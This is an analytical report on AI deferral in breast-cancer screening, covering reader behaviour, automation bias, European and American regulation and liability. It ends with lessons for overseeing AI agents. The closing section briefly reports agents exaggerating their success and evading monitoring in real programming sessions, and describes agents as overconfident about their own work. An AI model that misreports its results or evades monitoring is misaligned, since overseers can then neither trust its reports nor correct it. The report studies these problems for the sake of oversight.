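*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in PRAIM, the German study, radiologists using the AI viewer took a median of 16 seconds to read an examination tagged normal, 30 seconds for one the model left unclassified, and 99 seconds for one that set off the safety net. The tag itself may not explain the shorter reading time for normal examinations, because the model mostly tags easy ones, which radiologists would probably read quickly anyway. The researchers could record times only in the AI viewer, so they couldn't compare these with times for similar examinations read without a tag.

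The comparison is even harder because some radiologists switched to their usual software for untagged examinations. The 30 seconds therefore comes only from those who stayed in the AI viewer for these harder cases. The viewer also had a separate list that presented the tagged examinations one after another for fast reading, so the 16 seconds partly reflects long runs of easy cases. The weighting that corrected the cancer and recall rates can't correct the times, because there are no reading times for the control group.

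The radiologists' decisions are better evidence of whether the tag made them careless. The model also scored the control group's examinations, but the radiologists who read them never saw the result.

| Examinations the model classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

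The PRAIM researchers suggest that the tag may discourage needless recalls. These raw counts don't support that, since radiologists who could see the tag questioned just as many of these examinations. They found fewer cancers, but the difference is of borderline statistical significance. The comparison may also understate the tag's effect, because in 59% of the AI group only one of the two readers used the AI viewer.

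### The 93 cancers that arbiters dismissed

Readers can also err by ignoring the model. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, arbiters overruled it on 93 women with cancer whom it had correctly flagged. Thirteen of these cancers had been found at that screen, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screen. The totals for women with cancer in this table are calculated from published percentages.

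| Women the model flagged | Total | Arbiters overruled the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screen | About 332 | 13 | 4% |
| Interval cancer | About 37 | 28 | 76% |
| Cancer found at the next screen | About 68 | 52 | 76% |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |

The arbiters were very good at recognising the cancers that readers had found at the time. But they dismissed the model's flags on women whose cancers were found later as often as its flags on healthy women, so their review added almost nothing to the model's output for the women with later cancers.

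The model often gave the arbiters little useful information. Experts had marked the position of 84 of the overruled cancers. The model had boxed only the cancer in 24 of these cases, boxed the cancer and other places in 20, found one cancer but missed another in four, and boxed only the wrong place in 36. The overruled cases had an average of 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. The product showed no score beside a box, so the arbiters couldn't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one.

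Sensitivity would have risen from 49.2% to about 52.6% if the arbiters had accepted the 24 clear cases, and to about 56% if they had accepted all 48 in which the model had located a cancer. But they could not know which flags marked these cancers, and accepting every flag would have meant recalling about 48 additional healthy women for each of the 48 cancers. In practice, the arbiters recalled about four healthy women for each cancer.

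Earlier mammograms probably account for some of the dismissals. They were available for 75% of the overruled cancers, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated with the model. A spot that has not changed in three years is usually harmless, though some cancers grow slowly enough to look unchanged. The model could not use earlier images to check for change, and the arbiters may also have discounted its flags because they knew this. Of the 21 who answered a survey, 12 named it as a weakness, and 16 trusted the product only "somewhat" or not at all.

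Arbiters could have options besides recalling a woman or dismissing the model's flag. Among women whose flags were dismissed and who had no cancer at that screen, about 3.4% were diagnosed later, roughly four times the rate among all the women in the study. Warren and colleagues mention that the model could be used to offer selected groups earlier follow-up or additional imaging. This would suit women whose flags arbiters can neither confirm nor explain, though nobody has tested it on them.

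### Quick reviews in Aberdeen

In GEMINI, a colleague with a stopwatch timed the senior readers as they reviewed the 1,345 examinations of women whom the model had flagged but routine reading had cleared. De Vries and colleagues report the results according to how long the reviews took.

| Time taken | Reviews | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 (63%) | 7 | 3 |
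| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Three of the seven women recalled within 30 seconds had cancer, compared with eight of the 43 recalled after longer timed reviews, so short reviews were not necessarily careless. The readers seem to have decided more quickly when the answer was clear. Of the flags they rejected, they dismissed 54% because earlier images showed no notable change, 30% because the marked area looked benign, and 7% because the model had marked a calcified blood vessel.

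These are good reasons, but the outcomes are not yet known. If the 1,290 women whose flags the readers dismissed were later diagnosed with cancer at the same rate as the corresponding women in London, there would be about 43 diagnoses within about three years. The model and threshold were different, so the true number could be well above or below this. Once any cancers are diagnosed, reviewers will need to check whether the model had marked the right spot.

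Overruling the model is sound when the reader has information the model lacks, such as the position of an old scar. It makes the model less useful when readers demand stronger evidence from it than from a colleague. ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm study, suggests that this happens. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that consensus conferences recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the model and 14.2% of those flagged by just one radiologist. Of the women recalled, 22% in the first group and 3.4% in the second had cancer. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* puts the shares for invasive cancer alone at 13% and 3.07%. A thousand flags from the model alone thus led to 46 recalls and about ten cancers, while a thousand from one radiologist led to 142 recalls and about five cancers.

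On these figures, the conferences could probably have found more cancer by accepting more of the model's flags and fewer from single radiologists. But they may already have accepted nearly all the model's correct flags, in which case further recalls would mostly have been false alarms. The planned analysis of interval cancers should help to settle this.

### Trusting the model when it is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to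 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Real products don't err on 30% of examinations, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible but not how often they would be misled in practice.

AI can mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer as much as by placing a wrong mark. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS screening readers read 60 examinations without AI and again with it six weeks later. On 14 cancers that the AI product had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Its false alarms did not mislead them, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy examinations that it had wrongly flagged. The researchers deliberately chose a test set on which the product was wrong almost half the time.

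If the fall in sensitivity carried over to practice, a model that missed 10 of 100 cancers would lead readers to miss about three of those ten that they would otherwise have found. AI support would be worthwhile only if its marks helped them find at least three or four more of the other 90. This is quite possible, since AI support improved radiologists' accuracy and helped them concentrate on suspicious areas in another eye-tracking experiment, described by RSNA (2025). Lowering the threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but reading would take longer. Median reading time in the British experiment rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

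People also follow bad advice from each other. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

Telling readers where an opinion came from may help. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four second readers the marks of a first reader, either a radiologist or a model, and disclosed the source in a random half of cases. The second readers' correction rate was 19.1% when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the model as a wrong one from a radiologist. Final accuracy was still lower when the model read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the model raised more false alarms than the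 second readers could remove.

The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the model had marked, but none that a radiologist had marked. The cancers were mostly small or subtle, and the model's many false marks may have made its correct ones less convincing. The readers are unlikely to have dismissed the marks because they came from the model, since in six of the 13 cases they did not know the source. One of the study's authors works for the company that makes the product.

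### A caseload with more disease in it

A deferral rule removes mostly healthy people from the clinician's list, so disease becomes more common among those who remain. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied an extreme case of this in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. Three radiologists reread 758 old mammograms without knowing that half were from women with cancer.

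| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Reread without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Reread with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common among the cases and began to flag weaker signs. They think the AI, whose threshold came from ordinary screening, then partly reversed this change. With the AI's help, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed without it but missed 39 they had found without it.

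The shift in a real programme would almost certainly be smaller. In this study, 50% of the examinations contained cancer, compared with about 1.6% of those not tagged normal in PRAIM's AI group and 7.2% of those with the highest score in MASAI. The study's radiologists also lacked earlier images, and no patient depended on their decisions.

The Córdoba trial provides some evidence from live screening. Its radiologists read only the 36% of examinations that the model had not cleared, yet they raised about 190 more false alarms than unaided readers did on the full set. Either the higher proportion of disease in the cases they read or the model's marks could have caused this.

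This kind of shift can make a forecast inaccurate even when the deferral rule is still right. In the earlier CoDoC example, the band just above the threshold held 988 healthy women, and clinicians were right about 90% of them and 70% of the cancers. Suppose that, once clinicians know every case they see is doubtful, their accuracy falls to 75% on healthy women and rises to 85% on cancers. The advantage of deferring, A, falls only from 0.0132 to 0.0126, so the rule still sends the band to a clinician. But false flags rise from 99 to 247, while clinicians catch only 0.4 more cancers on average. A hospital should therefore re-estimate its clinicians' accuracy after a few months of deferral instead of relying on earlier records.

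### Fatigue, skill and training

So far, fatigue is only a suspected problem. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, list fatigue and rapid reading among the causes of missed findings but present no new data. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations assume changes in workload don't affect how well people read.

PRAIM's average reading times suggest that the work could become more intense. A radiologist with 100 examinations, 57 of them tagged normal, would need about 85 minutes. If the model cleared those 57 and the hospital filled the freed time with other deferred cases, the radiologist would read 76 harder examinations instead of 43. Shorter sessions might prevent fatigue but would use up some of the time saved.

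Sánchez's search found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, which came from another field. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients during the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% during the three months after. Differences between the patients or seasonal changes might explain some of the fall. Deferral may also affect skill differently, because it takes away easy cases but leaves clinicians plenty of practice with difficult ones.

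A screening service would struggle to notice a similar loss. Someone who reads 5,000 mammograms a year sees only about 45 screen-detected cancers, too few to reveal a drop of several percentage points. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform without AI but says nobody yet knows how often to hold them or how large a change they could detect. For mammography, testing readers on a standard set of old cases would be more practical than waiting for enough new cancers.

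The effect on trainees has not been measured either, and Sánchez lists it as a question for future trials. Dratsch's results are somewhat concerning because the least experienced radiologists were the most easily misled. General training about AI may not be enough to protect them. In a trial Sánchez describes, 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of such training, and wrong suggestions from a language model still impaired their diagnoses. However, the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

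There may also be fewer places for new readers to train. A British service that screens 25,000 women a year needs 50,000 first and second reads, enough for ten people to meet the 5,000-a-year minimum. If a model did the second reads, about 25,000 would be left, enough for five people. A service that wants to keep training new readers might therefore have to give them examinations that the model could have handled.

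## Approval, legal duties and liability when no clinician sees a case

As of December 2026, a manufacturer can get European approval for a model that clears mammograms or chest X-rays with no clinician looking at them, but other rules still stop many hospitals from using it that way. Device law covers what a company may sell, while screening rules and radiation law cover who must read an image. Radiation law does not apply to photographs of skin. If a patient the model cleared has cancer, a court would have no clinician's reading to judge, so a claim would have to target either the product itself or the hospital's decision to use it. No court appears to have decided such a case yet.

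### What a European certificate allows

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the class of diagnostic software depends on the harm a wrong decision could cause. Most diagnostic software is in Class IIa. Software is in Class IIb if an error could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health, and in Class III if an error could lead to death or irreversible harm. For all three classes, a notified body (an independent organisation authorised by a government) must assess the manufacturer's evidence and quality controls before the product goes on sale.

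| Product | Class | What it may do without a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| ChestLink | IIb | Report chest X-rays it finds normal |
| DERM | III | Discharge patients whose skin lesions it judges benign |
| Vara | IIb | Report clearly normal mammograms in organised screening |

NHS England says DERM is a Class III device, and The Next Web says Vara is Class IIb. These classes are hard to reconcile, because a missed breast cancer can kill just as a missed melanoma can, though EU guidance leaves manufacturers and notified bodies some room for judgement. The difference matters to a buyer because the maker of a Class III device must publish a summary of its safety and clinical performance, while the maker of Class IIb software need not. Vara has not said which notified body assessed its product, so a screening programme should ask the company for its clinical evaluation.

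In that evaluation, the manufacturer must show that the benefits outweigh the risks for the stated use, and it must keep collecting data after launch. The regulation sets no minimum sensitivity or limit on missed cancers, and it does not require a trial in which no clinician read some of the examinations.

A certificate covers only the use the manufacturer declared. If a hospital let a product certified as a second reader clear mammograms alone, the hospital could take on the manufacturer's legal duties, including proving that the new use is safe.

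Great Britain has its own device regulations but still accepts European certificates, until at least mid-2030 for devices that meet the current EU rules. This arrangement allows English hospitals to use DERM. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

### American triage software leaves every image to be read

The FDA defines radiology triage software much more narrowly than researchers do. Under the federal definition, the software may alert a clinician to an urgent image but may not remove any case from the reading queue. In its categories for software that detects or diagnoses disease on an image, the FDA likewise assumes that a clinician still does a full review.

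Recent clearances follow this pattern. One product flags three-dimensional mammograms that may need faster review (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Platform for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*). In November 2026, the FDA cleared another product for nine findings on abdominal and pelvic CT scans, again as an addition to ordinary reading (Hall, 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*). The agency has also given "breakthrough" status to a product that drafts chest X-ray reports (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*). That status gives a developer closer contact with the FDA during review but does not allow it to sell the product.

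The FDA does not appear to have cleared any radiology product that leaves normal images unread. Companies bring most devices to the American market by claiming that they are equivalent to an existing device, but a company could not simply claim that this kind of product was equivalent to existing triage software. It would probably need the De Novo route, which the FDA uses for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

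IDx-DR, the eye-screening device, took that route in 2018, and its trial gives an idea of the evidence the FDA might want. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics. The device reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, exceeding the required thresholds of 85% and 82.5%, which were fixed in advance. The trial tested the device in the setting and role for which the company wanted approval, which PRAIM did not do for Vara's product.

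### Changing a threshold after approval

Approval also has to cover later changes, because thresholds need resetting as scanners and patients change. In the EU, the manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for any change to a certified device that could affect its safety or performance. A company can avoid seeking a new approval for every site by including a method for setting local thresholds in the product it submits. Vara appears to have done this with its monitoring system, ATMON.

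A hospital that sets a threshold outside the manufacturer's instructions may become responsible for the device as though it had made it.

In the United States, a company can get changes to a device approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong, and the FDA approves it along with the device. The company can then make those changes without a new application. The chest X-ray product in Hall (2026), *FDA Clears Emerging AI-Powered CXR Software from Qure.ai*, has such a plan. A hospital should ask whether the plan covers the threshold, because it may cover only other parts of the software.

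### Who has to read the image

Kelly and colleagues report that the NHS breast screening programme requires two human readers. This is a programme rule, so the NHS could change it without new legislation. The national screening software would also have to change. At the time of their study, it could not record a model's result automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the model could not supply.

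Removing both readers would be harder. Under the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, a British hospital must make sure that someone records a clinical evaluation of every X-ray exposure. The regulations give such tasks to suitably trained people authorised by the employer. As the rules are usually understood, a model can't fill that role, so a British hospital can't yet leave a chest X-ray to a model alone. The regulations don't apply to DERM because photographing a mole involves no ionising radiation.

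The equivalent EU directive, from 2013, makes a doctor or other qualified professional responsible for evaluating the outcome of each exposure. It does not specify whether that person has to look at every image, so member states could interpret it differently. Some of Vara's customers work under national guidelines that bar autonomous clearing altogether.

In the United States, the Mammography Quality Standards Act requires a qualified physician to interpret each mammogram, and the report must include that physician's name. Even if the FDA approved a model to clear mammograms without a physician, clinics could not use it that way until these rules changed.

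| Examination | Could a model replace the second reader? | Could it go unread by any person? |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram in England | Only if the programme changes its rule, or in an approved study | Not under current radiation rules |
| Chest X-ray in England | One reader is already normal | Not under current radiation rules |
| Skin lesion photograph in England | No second reader required for most patients | Yes, with DERM |
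| Mammogram in the United States | One reader is already normal | Not under current mammography law |
| Mammogram in the EU | Depends on national rules | Depends on national rules |

European data protection law may also apply. It gives people a right not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them, and clearing someone of cancer could well count as one. Because the decision uses health data, a hospital would need the patient's explicit consent or a specific law that allows it. A screening programme that intends to leave mammograms unread by clinicians should settle this before it sends out invitations.

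### The AI Act's oversight duty from August 2028

The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Medical software counts as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it (Taylor Wessing, *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*), so all three products in the earlier table qualify.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A system already on the market in August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, both the company and the user must comply by 2 August 2030 if the system is intended for public authorities, which may include many public hospitals.

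It is unclear whether a model that clears images without a clinician can satisfy the oversight duty. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is failing, override its output and stop it. Oversight measures should suit the system's risks and autonomy. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the article also requires two people to confirm each match. It has no such rule for medical devices, which suggests that a person need not check every result.

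In VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), Vara describes ATMON as the continuous human oversight that the Act will require. ATMON can return a whole site to full reading, but nobody can override the result for a particular woman if nobody has seen her mammogram. A regulator might therefore want more, such as people reading a sample of the cleared examinations.

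Hospitals will also have to assign oversight to competent people and keep the system's automatic records for at least six months. That minimum is far too short for screening, since an interval cancer may appear up to three years after a woman is cleared. A hospital that deleted its records after six months could not show which version of the system had cleared her, or at what threshold.

The rules may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed regulating medical AI mainly under device law, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. The European Parliament was due to vote on the revision of device law in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

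### A missed cancer and the law of negligence

Suppose a screening programme lawfully lets a certified model clear low-scoring mammograms. The model clears a 58-year-old woman's mammogram, and no one reads it. Eighteen months later she finds a lump, which proves to be a 3 cm cancer that has spread to her lymph nodes. She wants compensation for the delayed diagnosis.

Negligence law varies by country, but English law shows the main difficulties. A patient suing for negligence would have to prove that someone owed her a duty of care, that they fell below a reasonable standard, and that this made her worse off.

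When a person has read the images, the court can ask whether a competent reader would have cleared them. In *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal upheld findings of negligence against cervical screeners who had reported abnormal slides as negative. No one read this woman's images, so the court would have to ask whether the hospital acted reasonably in relying on the model.

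**The hospital** would have a good defence if it had used the model as certified, followed national rules, tested it on local cases and monitored it afterwards. Its defence would be much weaker if a scanner update had lowered the model's scores and no one had checked. The woman might also complain that nobody told her a machine alone would assess her mammogram, but she would need to show that she would have chosen differently had she known.

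Even a careless hospital could argue that a human reader might have missed the cancer too. In the Córdoba trial, one of the two radiologists also missed nearly every cancer that the model cleared. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a competent reader should have caught cancers like these.

The clinician who never saw the images is the least likely to be liable, because they made no reading that could be wrong. A clinical director who ignored warnings about the model could be at fault, as could a family doctor who felt a lump and dismissed it because the screening result was normal. For NHS work, the employer would normally pay the damages.

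The manufacturer would be liable in negligence only if it had been careless in designing or testing the model or in warning users about its limits. One missed cancer would not prove carelessness, because every screening method misses some. The manufacturer would hold most of the evidence about design and testing.

The woman must also show that the delay caused harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake had delayed a man's cancer diagnosis and cut his estimated chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. He lost in the House of Lords because he would probably not have survived long-term even with a prompt diagnosis. A woman with breast cancer might have a stronger claim if she could show that an earlier diagnosis would probably have spared her chemotherapy or more extensive surgery.

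### The same cancer under the new product liability rules

In the EU, the woman could also bring a claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if the manufacturer was not careless. The directive explicitly covers software and AI and allows claims for psychological harm, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025).

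She would still need to prove a defect, an injury and a link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Her best argument may rest on a provision that requires a court to consider any failure to prevent harm by a product whose whole purpose is to prevent it. She could compare the model to a smoke alarm that failed to sound during a fire. The manufacturer would answer that nobody is entitled to expect a model to find every cancer, and that its instructions gave the expected miss rate. The case may then depend on whether the model missed cancers more often than the instructions stated, or missed one so obvious that almost any reader would have seen it.

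The directive makes these points easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses or has broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. From August 2028, a breach of the AI Act might count as breaking such a rule. If the technical evidence makes proof excessively difficult, the woman may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that the company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

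The hospital is not strictly liable under the directive for the care it provides. But if it substantially modifies the software outside the manufacturer's control, for example by changing how the model selects which women to clear, it could be liable as a manufacturer.

EU member states must adopt the new Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Unless a later update changes it substantially, software supplied earlier generally stays under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. Only about a third of member states had published draft laws by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so some will probably miss the deadline. Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time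 Updates*. In the rest of the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still applies, and it is uncertain whether that Act covers software supplied on its own.

A patient normally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. The final deadline is usually ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Overruling a flag that was right

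A clinician who dismisses a correct flag is more exposed to liability than one who never saw the case, because the patient can point to a named person, an image and a computer record that the model had found the cancer. Arbiters in the London study by Warren and colleagues often dismissed correct flags.

To test how jurors might react, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a fictional radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Some participants read that an AI system had also missed it, and others read that the system had found it.

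| Share who thought the radiologist had failed in their duty | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

Telling participants how often the system was wrong tended to make them more lenient. In a later experiment by the same group, about 75% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI result already visible. The share fell to about 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result.

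The experiments used short online descriptions, without the expert witnesses or jury discussion of a real trial. English clinical negligence cases have no jury. The experiments also did not test what people would think if no radiologist had seen the scan. Still, the results give radiologists a reason to worry about rejecting flags. That worry could harm patients if it led radiologists to accept more flags, because nearly all the flags that the London arbiters rejected were on women without cancer.

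The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, in *ESR Essentials*) treat AI as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may overrule without explaining why in the report. Leaving out the explanation saves time, but a brief reason, such as "unchanged since the last screen", would be valuable evidence if the patient later sued. The hospital could store the reason outside the report. It should also record how often the model's flags are false, since a court will otherwise see only the correct flag that the radiologist overruled.

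### Professional bodies, manufacturers and patients

Schiaffino and colleagues accept that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, provided that programmes monitor recalls, biopsies and cancers found. They do not recommend leaving images unread. American radiologists have been more openly opposed. In 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that the agency probably could not assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without stricter testing and monitoring. Radiologists have a financial interest in keeping this work, but the lack of trials in which images actually went unread supports their caution.

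Manufacturers mostly object to being regulated twice. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that a company making cancer-detection software for pathology must already prove its clinical validity and monitor its safety, so a separate AI assessment would add no meaningful check for patients. The argument is more convincing for testing and paperwork than for human oversight, because device law has no general rule on who must be able to step in when a model works alone. EU lawmakers kept both sets of rules in 2026 but gave the Commission power to remove requirements that device law already covers equally well.

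Patient groups seem to have published little specifically about examinations that no clinician reads. Nash and colleagues cite a survey that found low support for autonomous AI, which suggests that many patients would want to be told when no clinician will read their examination. They might also want to be offered a human reader, though none of the device rules described here gives them a right to one.

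## What clinical evidence implies for human oversight of advanced AI

Some proposals for keeping advanced AI safe rely on the system asking a human when it is unsure, much as a diagnostic system defers to a clinician. Clinical experience suggests that this can work for frequent tasks whose results someone later checks, such as routine programming. It gives much less reason to rely on deferral for long or novel tasks, because AI agents have been poor at recognising their own errors and nobody has enough similar cases to set a threshold for deferring.

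### An agent that assumes the worst

An AI agent is a model that can act, for example by editing files or sending emails. According to *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent should hand a decision to a human when the risk of an error outweighs the benefit of acting alone. If an error is 50 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2%. This simple rule assumes that the human will get the answer right, whereas CoDoC also estimates how often the clinician errs.

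Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose a more cautious agent for situations in which designers can't list everything that might go wrong. The agent learns from rewards between 0 and 1. It has a mentor, either a human or a trusted program, who can choose an action on its behalf. It also keeps many models of how the world might work, weighted by how well each has predicted events so far. At every step, the agent does the following:

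1. It keeps the models with the most weight until together they hold more than a share β of the total, such as 95%.
2. For each plan, it finds the lowest reward that any of these models predicts. It prefers the plan with the best worst case, Y.
3. It draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward X that the mentor would earn.
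4. It lets the mentor act if X is greater than Y plus a random positive amount, or if Y is zero.

Suppose a model with 90% of the weight predicts a reward of 0.9 for a new plan, while another with 8% predicts a disaster and no reward. Both predict 0.5 for a familiar plan. With β at 95%, the agent keeps both models and prefers the familiar plan. If the draw gives the mentor a reward of 0.8 and the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, the mentor acts 15% of the time. With β at 85%, the agent keeps only the first model and carries out the new plan without asking.

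Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its chance of asking falls towards zero. They also limit the chance that the agent will ever cause an event that has never happened before. For events that its models can represent, that chance is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the weight the agent initially gives to a model that matches the real world except that the event ends all reward. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% requires a β of at least 99.999999%.

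The designers don't have to describe the disaster, whereas a hospital needs past cancers to tune its deferral rule. But the proof assumes that one of the agent's models of its environment is correct, and the mentor could still cause the disaster. The full method also needs too much computation to run in any complex environment. A practical version would have to approximate the agent's uncertainty, and someone would have to test the approximation, much as hospitals test a model's scores.

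### Six conditions behind clinical deferral

| Condition | Breast screening | AI agent on long or novel tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow question | Yes: recall the woman or not | No: many possible actions, and several reasons to ask |
| A score that tracks error | Yes, though some cancers score low | Weakly, in tests so far |
| Outcomes that someone can check later | Yes, within about three years | Often for code, seldom for one-off decisions |
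| Many similar cases | Yes, millions a year in England | Only for routine parts of the work |
| A human competent at the task | Yes, trained readers | Yes for the user's own wishes, doubtful for work beyond the user's skill |
| A model with no stake in being checked | Yes | Depends on how developers trained it |

Without one narrow question, people may not even agree on when an agent should ask. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer science students judged 156 short scenarios, such as whether an agent asked to tidy a folder may permanently delete a file. All three agreed on only 79. However, when a written rule settled the matter, the three models tested on such cases were right at least 97% of the time. An organisation can therefore recreate a narrow question for some actions by writing a rule.

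Long tasks also provide fewer outcomes to learn from. A task with 200 steps gives only one outcome, compared with 200 outcomes from 200 mammograms. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) explains that many routes can lead to a correct result, so only the final outcome can show whether the agent's confidence was justified.

An outcome measure may be unreliable if it records only whether users accepted the AI's work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 real programming sessions. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything and 56% when they wrote the code together. Yet the code written almost entirely by agents had about three times as many detected security flaws per line.

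A mammography model's training does not depend on whether a person checks its output, but an agent's training may well reward finishing without help. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, note that current training does not penalise an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of their sessions, which found that agents exaggerated their success in 1.8% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9%. These shares are small, but a deferral rule that relies on an agent's own report of success has no protection against exaggeration.

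### How well models recognise their own errors

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. The same models then estimated the chance that each finished solution was correct. The AUC here measures how well those estimates distinguish successes from failures, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUC | AUC when told to look for bugs |
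|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The inflated estimates are easier to fix, because a user can lower them all or raise the threshold, as a hospital does after a scanner update. The low AUCs are more serious, since no threshold can separate good work from bad if both receive the same estimates. By comparison, Leibig's mammography model had an AUC of 0.95. If a company accepted all work rated 70% or higher without review, it would miss 72% of the failures, or 45% if the model had first looked for bugs. In Córdoba, the screening model cleared about 5% of the cancers.

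Claude's doubts during the work were hardly more useful. Its estimates of success fell in 97% of tasks as the work went on, but they fell about as much when it succeeded as when it failed. Another model could not easily serve as a second reader either. Before starting, all three models made the same prediction about success in 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

These models are about a year old, and newer ones may assess their own work more accurately. But *Blind Spots* (October 2026) still found that every model it tested overestimated its success on command-line tasks, by 13 to 38 percentage points on one set and 15 to 41 on a harder set. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that every model it tested was overconfident on short Python exercises, although most predicted better than chance which exercises they would solve.

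### How often agents stop to ask

In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it or objected to its work in about half. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), based on 500,000 sessions, reports more favourable results. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it asked more often than users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues may have found a much lower rate of asking partly because their sample consists of open-source developers who chose to share their sessions.

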